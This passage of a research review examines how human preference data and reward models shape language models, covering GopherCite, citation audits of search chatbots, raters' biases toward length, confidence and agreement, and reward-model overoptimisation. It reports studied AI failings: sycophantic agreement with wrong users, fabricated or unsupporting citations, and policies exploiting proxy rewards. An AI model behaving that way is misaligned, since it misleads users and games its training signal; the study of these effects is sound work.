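Labellers did not always prefer answers that were supported by evidence. They judged about two-thirds of GopherCite's ELI5 answers plausible and supported, but preferred its best answers to Reddit's in only 42.9 ± 7.4% of comparisons. This figure is not comparable with WebGPT's 69%, because Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, which made the Reddit answers stronger. In the GopherCite test, labellers' preferences often depended on how an answer was organised, and one labeller remarked that the two answers sometimes contained much the same information in different words.

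GopherCite can also say "I don't know" when its reward model scores its best draft below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of plausible and supported answers rose from 80% to about 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to about 80% on ELI5. For every 100 Natural Questions items, this reduces bad answers from 20 to about 7 and good answers from 80 to about 63. So the reward model could predict, to some extent, which answers labellers would accept as supported.

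### Supported but untrue

Menick and colleagues then tested how well support indicated truth. They ran the supervised version of GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with the reward model choosing among 16 drafts, and had people evaluate the same answers in two ways. In the usual evaluation, with the quotations shown, labellers found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When labellers saw no quotations but could consult the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they found only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

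Only 22.4% of the answers were truthful. Since 97% were informative, the low score came from false answers rather than evasive ones. More than 60% of the answers rated plausible and supported were untrue, even if every truthful answer received that rating.

Some of these answers presented a figure of speech or fiction as fact. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, in which firemen do this. Labellers marked both answers as plausible and supported.

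The researchers attribute this partly to gaps in their preparation. The instructions to labellers mentioned truth, but the training data had no such cases, so the problem never came up in quality checks. Labellers' comments suggest they knew these claims were not literally true.

The requirement to quote causes a more basic problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so GopherCite has nothing to quote for the true answer, but it can find a passage for the false one that is close enough for a labeller to accept. It can do well where someone has written a rebuttal. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the 10% myth.

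The gap is probably much smaller on everyday factual questions. But on TruthfulQA, citations and training on human judgements brought almost no overall improvement. Plain Gopher, GopherCite's underlying model, gave truthful and informative answers 21.2% of the time. Its answers were truthful more often, at 31.0%, partly because they were less committal.

WebGPT scored 75% for truthfulness on the same benchmark, so a system with citations can do much better than GopherCite did. The two systems had different underlying models and different evaluators, so no single cause clearly explains the gap. WebGPT probably did better partly because its labellers rated the trustworthiness of sources, while GopherCite accepted whatever pages Google returned.

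### Citations in deployed search chatbots

Search engines and chatbots now routinely cite web pages, and users tend to like answers with many citations. Audits of these products test whether the citations let a reader check the answer, which was their purpose in WebGPT and GopherCite. The audits don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because they have no supervised baseline.

AI assistants' answers about the news often failed that test in 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, according to the German broadcaster DW. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31% of answers,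 according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*.

A citation can fail because its source does not exist or because the source does not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Lack of support seems to be more common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, using a web-search tool. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the claim only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the group.

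As the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit from 2 to 150 tool calls, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model judged whether claims were supported and failed any it was uncertain about, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. The researchers also ran the models in their own system, so the figures do not describe the companies' finished products.

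The best-studied finished product is Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above its search results. Three audits in 2026 produced very different figures. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) used short factual questions with known answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions, many of them long and detailed.

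| Audit | Answers checked | Text used for checking | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 1,609 | The passages that the citations point to | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | 7,491 | Full text of all the pages an answer cites | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474 | Pages cited for the particular statement | 57%, after correction |

Differences in method probably account for much of this spread. Webb's approach misses support that appears elsewhere on a cited page. Xu and colleagues looked at whole pages and accepted vaguer support, which makes a high rate of support more likely. They found 11% of claims unsupported. Most of these were facts that no cited page mentioned, but 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. The 11% figure may be too high, because they could not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them,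 the unsupported share would fall to about 5%.

Using an automatic classifier, Agnoli and colleagues found support for only 47% of cited statements. A manual check of 100 statements showed that the classifier was too strict, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 95% of health claims, though from only 74 answers. Both studies tested the same product on the same subject, so the remaining explanations for the difference are the questions, the method and any changes Google made between April and September.

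An answer with several claims can easily contain one that its sources don't support. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, only 42% of answers had support for every claim. Webb found that 91% of answers answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi, the company behind Webb's analysis, sells tools for building the kind of AI model that did the checking. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not reflect what people search for, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

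Better-supported answers are also not reliably better. Agnoli and colleagues had a model judge score the health answers against criteria written by physicians, and found essentially no correlation between that score and the share of supported statements (0.01, where 1 is perfect). Answers without citations earned 40% of the available points, and answers with them earned 39%. Classifier errors could hide a weak relationship, and there was a slight one for short questions (0.06). One possible explanation is that the model answers largely from what it learned in training and then looks for pages that seem to match, in which case checking the citations would reveal little about where the answer came from.

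In Webb's results, answers became more accurate but less often fully supported after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. On 158 questions asked both before and after the change, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

A wrong answer can also cite a page that has the right one. According to the Miami Herald article, one overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member. An audit of citations would catch that error, but it would miss a false claim that the cited page supports. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, wrote a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship and ranked himself first. When he searched the next day for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists,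 Google listed him first and cited his victory.

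## What do people reward when they choose the better response?

People tend to prefer accurate responses when everything else is equal, but they penalise obvious faults more heavily than factual errors. They also favour responses that sound confident, run longer, use more formatting, cite more sources or agree with the user. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it is often unclear whether these features mislead people or accompany other qualities that people have good reason to want.

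### How much errors count

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much different errors lower people's opinion of a response. They collected 900 responses to three kinds of request: summarise a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. Four models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were the datasets' own reference texts. One group of labellers rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same responses for ten types of error:

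- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's limits, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

In summarisation the request contains the article, so inconsistency with the request is a failure of faithfulness.

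The researchers then used a regression to predict the overall score from the errors:

$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_i w_i e_i$$

Here *b* is the predicted score of a response with no errors, *e* is 1 if the second group found a given error and 0 if not, and *w* is the number of points that error takes off the score. The regression is a lasso, which shrinks all the weights and sets the weakest to zero.

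Refusal had the largest weight. Ignoring the requested format lowered the score by 0.76 points, more than twice as much as a factual error (0.35). Irrelevance lowered it by 0.60 and inconsistency with the request by 0.21. Harmful content, poor grammar, overstepping a chatbot's limits and self-contradiction had no weight, but they were so rare in this sample that we can infer little about how much people mind them.

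People can only penalise the factual errors they notice, so the low weight on these errors doesn't mean that people don't care about them. The regression also relies on the second group's marks, which were least consistent for factual errors. Agreement between labellers was 0.64 on whether a response contained a factual error and 0.94 on whether it was a refusal, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Random mistakes in the marks for factual errors would make the estimated weight too small.

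Overall impressions also affected judgements of fact. As an attention check, some pairs included a response the model had written for a different prompt. Labellers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They rightly marked the mismatched responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than other responses.

### Confidence

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Labellers checked 1,500 responses for errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 themselves, about 60 in each style, to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found an error.

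| Style | Factual error: labellers | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: labellers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Labellers found factual errors in fewer assertive responses than cautious ones, while the researchers found them in about twice as many assertive responses as cautious ones. Labellers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough, since they cover only about 60 responses per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing for. Still, labellers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did in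 every style, and the gap was widest for assertive responses. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors labellers reported.

The labellers were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses they checked for seven types of error, and the median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. That suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time to look anything up.

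Ratings of assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68, where 1 is perfect), and ratings of complexity correlated somewhat less (0.53). These correlations don't show which causes which, since good answers may simply sound more assured. Llama 2, the one model in the experiment trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Because the models also differed in other ways, Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

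### Length and formatting

Length affects votes on LMArena more than any other feature of style, according to an analysis by Arena, which runs the voting site. Researchers usually estimate such effects with the kind of regression that Stiennon and colleagues used for summary length. The coefficient is the change in a response's log-odds of winning when it is one standard deviation longer than the other response.

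*SciArena* (2025), which describes a site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, reports a length coefficient of 0.14 for votes on that site and 0.25 for LMArena's general chatbot votes. If two responses were otherwise evenly matched, the longer one would have about a 53.5% chance of winning on the first site and 56% on the second. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a coefficient of 0.33, or about 58%, for LMArena's web-search chatbots. The coefficient fell to 0.16 when users asked for a simple fact, so the preference for longer responses varies with the kind of question.

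The effect is much weaker in some preference data. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd workers, preferred responses average about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

Formatting affects votes separately from length, though longer answers also tend to have more formatting. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare chatbots. They accounted for which model wrote each response and estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together. One standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, and the same increase in length raised them by 8%. Using a wider variety of words had the largest effect, at 17%. In an even contest, the extra bold text would raise the chance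 of winning from 50% to about 52.6%.

Such small effects add up when a model has a consistent style. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site, a similar adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

Adjusting a ranking for style may remove real differences in quality, because a longer answer may be more complete and headings may make it easier to use. If style only distracted voters, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to the results of tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many such tests. The correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the adjusted rankings reflect ability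 better. However, the drop from adjusting for formatting could be chance, and most of these tests measure abilities that everyday French conversations seldom need. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that LMArena has shown adjusted rankings by default since May 2025.

There is more direct evidence that length can be a proxy for content. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and measured how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. An answer with one standard deviation more of this unique content was 4.2 percentage points more likely to be preferred. With content held constant, extra length no longer helped. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length also made them worse at predicting preferences, and more than doubled their failure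 rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

Extra length is not always useful. In a comparison of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people preferred longer answers, and that the preferred answers tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria. This was true for both short and long case descriptions.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people favour it when they choose between responses. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF preference data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then used a regression on these features to predict which response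 people had preferred. The regression was correct for 71% of the pairs held back for testing, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people chose, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is wrong.

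A measure of sycophancy should not count agreement with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three sets of human preferences. A model judge assessed whether each user's claim was valid, then rated how far each response endorsed or challenged it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

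| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (LMArena's former name) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement mostly where it was appropriate, which makes the 2023 finding from the same data less worrying. Chatbot Arena users, however, favoured agreement most when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. They were voting on replies to their own messages, which may explain part of the difference. Participants in Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred responses that challenged such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on who is judging and what they have been asked to do. Their figures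 also depend on the model judge, which matched the majority human label on 92% of the examples used to check it.

### Citations

Citations can make an answer look reliable even to a reader who never opens them. In the Search Arena study, Miroyan and colleagues analysed about 12,000 votes on answers from web-search chatbots and found that users favoured answers with more citations. The coefficient of 0.21 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning an otherwise even comparison.

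The researchers then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27, so irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Answers with many citations may also contain more useful information, and the researchers stress that their analysis can't show what caused the votes. But if users had been checking the citations, irrelevant ones should have helped much less.

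By contrast, SciArena's voters, who were researchers able to consult the cited papers, clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. In their reanalysis, Hou and colleagues found that one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while drawing on a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8. In a second, much smaller dataset, judges with doctoral-level training penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list.

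### What disagreement does to training

Labellers disagree more when the two responses are alike. Gooding and Mansoor report that, in the Reddit summarisation data, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised baseline's summary with the human reference, but only about 65% of the time when the same RLHF policy had written both summaries. In the Search Arena study, experts agreed with the original user's vote 68% of the time in a small sample, excluding ties. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because only the user knows why they asked the question.

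Huang, Zong and colleagues point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that methods such as DPO typically treat response pairs that annotators disagreed on exactly like pairs they all agreed on.

Gooding and Mansoor tested how much this matters for summaries by training four reward models on 2,000 Reddit comparisons each. The first model was trained on the comparisons with the highest agreement, the second on those with the lowest, the third on a deliberate mixture, and the fourth on a random sample. The table shows how closely each model's scores followed experts' ratings of news summaries (1 means an identical ranking).

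| Training comparisons | Faithfulness | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Deliberate mixture | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The low-agreement set gave the worst results on every measure. The reward model trained on the mixture was the best at predicting labellers' choices on new Reddit summaries, but its scores matched faithfulness less than half as well as those of the model trained on high-agreement pairs.

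The exact figures may be unreliable, however. The random sample had a similar spread of agreement to the deliberate mixture, yet its correlation with faithfulness was twice as high. Each set was used to train only one reward model, so the particular comparisons chosen may have mattered as much as the level of agreement. When the researchers used the reward models to fine-tune a small summariser, the mixture again did best and the low-agreement set worst, but they measured this only with ROUGE, which scores word overlap.

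### Time, sources and expertise

The contrast between Search Arena and SciArena suggests that expertise and access to sources make people less likely to reward superficial features. But the two sites also differ in their questions and answers, so we can't tell from the votes which difference mattered most.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they showed crowd workers two replies to a user who believed it. One reply corrected the user and explained why the belief was false, while the other agreed persuasively. The workers, who could not use the internet, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false.

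How carefully people read probably matters too. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site's data, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. Consistent with this, Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by about 16% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3% in longer conversations. The effect of varied vocabulary, which a reader can't take in at a glance, hardly changed. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may have different questions or habits.

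Asking labellers to check for errors also changes their overall judgement. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the labellers who checked for specific errors also gave an overall score. For almost every error type, that score followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had rated only quality. This is a reason to expect more from procedures like WebGPT's, in which labellers assessed the support for each claim before choosing an answer.

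A simple choice between responses can work better than separate questions, however. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, and asked practising lawyers to judge it. When the lawyers compared two versions directly, they preferred the one meant to be better 67% of the time. When they scored the versions against a detailed list of criteria, the scores put them in the right order only 54% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long. This suggests that experts can recognise good work that a fixed list of criteria misses. The result doesn't show how well either method detects false statements, because the three levels represented overall quality.

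## How far can a reward model's score stand in for human judgement?

A reward model can predict which of two ordinary responses people will prefer about as well as another person can. Its score becomes less reliable once developers train a policy to raise that score, because training favours the responses that the reward model overrates. With enough training, the score can rise while people like the responses less. Researchers have measured this decline closely, but mostly with another reward model or a model judge in place of people.

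### Accuracy on new comparisons

The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the response a labeller preferred, on comparisons left out of its training. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model did almost as well as a second labeller.

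A reward model that is as accurate as a human labeller can still make different kinds of mistakes. One labeller may overlook a detail that another notices, and such mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons. A reward model scores the same pair the same way every time, so a bias affects every comparison of that kind.

To look for biases in the reward model, the researchers built pairs of summaries that differed in one respect. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But when the edit also made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the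 time. This bias towards longer summaries is mostly hidden in the overall figure for edits.

The reward models were also less accurate when both summaries came from policies already trained on feedback, which is the kind of text that matters most for further training. On these pairs, they agreed with labellers 62% of the time. People also disagree more about such pairs, so part of the drop is probably because the summaries are harder to choose between.

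A reward model's accuracy improves slowly with more data and larger models. In the summarisation experiment, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points and doubling the size raised it by about 0.4.

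### What training does to the score

A reward model is tested on responses that existing models wrote. Training then pushes a policy towards whatever responses the reward model scores highest. If the reward model badly overrates one response in a thousand, its test accuracy hardly changes, but a policy can learn to write that kind of response for every prompt.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to control how strongly each was optimised. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under stronger optimisation the labellers' preference for them fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction. Eventually the model's score became anti-correlated with human preference.

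The reward model was still a better target than ROUGE, which measures word overlap. When the researchers used best-of-n to select summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracing this rise and fall precisely would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human labellers. This model, which they called the "gold" model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the one it scored higher as the better response.

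The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

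$$d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The gold score, *R*, then followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score starts at zero for the untuned policy. α reflects how quickly optimisation improves the responses at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors later lower the score. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which has the same symbol.) Both values come from fitting the curve to data, separately for each method. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their scores stayed useful through more optimisation.

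For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of drafts:

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table works through an example with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
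| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak falls at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, or about 148 drafts. Going from 64 drafts to 148 more than doubles the computation but improves the selected answer by only about 0.01. Beyond the peak, extra drafts make the selected answer worse. With a better reward model, such as one with β = 0.2, the peak would rise to 1.25 and come at about 1,400 drafts.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts. It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

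Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so values of *d* can't be compared across the two methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Their results also cast doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. In their experiments, a policy at a given KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the penalty, so stopping training early would have had much the same effect. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

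### Why the gold score falls

Some disappointment is inevitable with any noisy measure. Suppose a response's proxy score equals its gold score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed around zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score *s* is then:

$$E[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy}=s] = s \cdot \frac{V_{\text{gold}}}{V_{\text{gold}} + V_{\text{noise}}}$$

*V* stands for variance. If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1. The expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can explain why gold scores fall short of proxy scores, but not why they would decline as proxy scores rise.

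Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This would be a reason to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Using their formula and some simplifying assumptions, they predicted, but did not test, that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add βd log *k* to the final gold score.

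The gold model is a learned stand-in for human judges. If it and a proxy both overrate long answers, the gold score will count a longer answer as an improvement. The experiment therefore measures how much goes wrong when one reward model imitates another. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. Quality as people judge it could start to fall before the gold score does.

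### A second reward model as a check

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter "validation" reward model on a different part of their data from the reward model that selected answers. For best-of-n, the validation model's predictions closely matched how often people preferred the selected answers to the supervised baseline's.

That was good enough for the researchers to use the validation model instead of labellers in experiments on model and dataset size. For instance, doubling the number of human demonstrations raised the policy's score by about 0.13, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 53%. They used human comparisons, not the validation model, to measure what reinforcement learning had added.

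One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-n can only choose among answers the baseline might have written, whereas reinforcement learning can produce new kinds of answer. Training the validation model on separate data protects only against errors specific to the first reward model. Both models learned from the same group of labellers, so both could reproduce the labellers' mistakes. This weakness matters even more when the same reward model is used for training and testing.

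### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation also affects DPO and similar methods, which fine-tune directly on preference data. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC. For each method, they tried seven settings of the parameter that controls how far the policy can move.

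Win rates against the human-written summaries rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the researchers let the policy move far from its starting point, it often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model declined soonest, and the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the result supports the overall shape more than the exact equation. GPT-4 judged the summaries, so this experiment too provides no direct evidence about human preferences.

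These methods still have an implicit reward, which is proportional to the log ratio between the probabilities that the tuned and original policies assign to a response. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this reward was higher for the preferred summary. For DPO and SLiC, that accuracy had little or no relationship with the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

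### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but could not fit a neat rule to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The gain depends on the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If *K* is much smaller than log *M*, the policy stays too close to its starting point to make full use of the data. If *K* is much larger, moving further from that point adds nothing and risks overoptimisation.

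The rule comes from treating optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws. If the quality of responses is normally distributed, the best of *n* responses beats the average by an amount that grows roughly with the square root of log *n*. Each further improvement therefore takes many more draws. The theory predicts that the gain grows similarly slowly with the number of comparisons, *M*. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

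Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, the highest gold score closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, though a curve based on log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%. The difference was clearer for the larger proxies, where the square-root curve fitted better. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

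The researchers selected or reweighted responses a model had already written and did not train any policies. They left tests with real training and human preferences to future work.

### Length as a shortcut

These curves don't show which features a reward model weights too heavily. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the most familiar one, length, in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning on three sets of preferences, including WebGPT's human comparisons.

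Training on the WebGPT data lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230 and raised the reward model's score by 0.82. When the researchers compared only answers within the same 20-token length band, the score rose by just 0.02 on average, or about 2% of the total gain. This figure is rough because the trained model's answers overlapped little in length with the baseline's. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, 15% of the gain remained. In the other two datasets, 27% of the gain remained for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

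They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The policy trained on this formula won 56% of comparisons with the supervised baseline, while the policy trained on the real reward model won 58%. Language models simulated the human judgements, and they may favour longer answers. But length alone can't explain the 56% win rate, because that policy's answers averaged only 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight baseline answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Training on the length formula evidently changed the answers in other ways too. A gain of this size is therefore weak evidence that the policy learned much about quality from the reward model.

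The original reward model for this dataset predicted only 61.5% of human choices, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Augmenting the data worked better, reducing the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. A reward model can therefore rely less on length, but a crude correction may also remove most of its ability to predict human choices.

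### Biases in newer reward models

Some newer reward models are biased towards short answers instead of long ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. For each school mathematics problem, they wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest model scored the correct answer above the wrong one far more often when the correct answer was long. Several of the newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

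Other biases resemble the human tendencies described in the previous section. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the five reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. Training a policy on these scores would discourage it from expressing doubt, even when doubt was justified.

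To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user, and the reward models favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists for two groups of responses, such as hedged and direct answers, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, *p*, scaled to length 1. They then removed that component before computing the score:

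$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Correcting the reward models reduced their biases related to length, hedging and an answer's position in a list. It did not solve sycophancy, because the correction that made the models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right. This suggests that the models represent the two kinds of agreement in similar ways.

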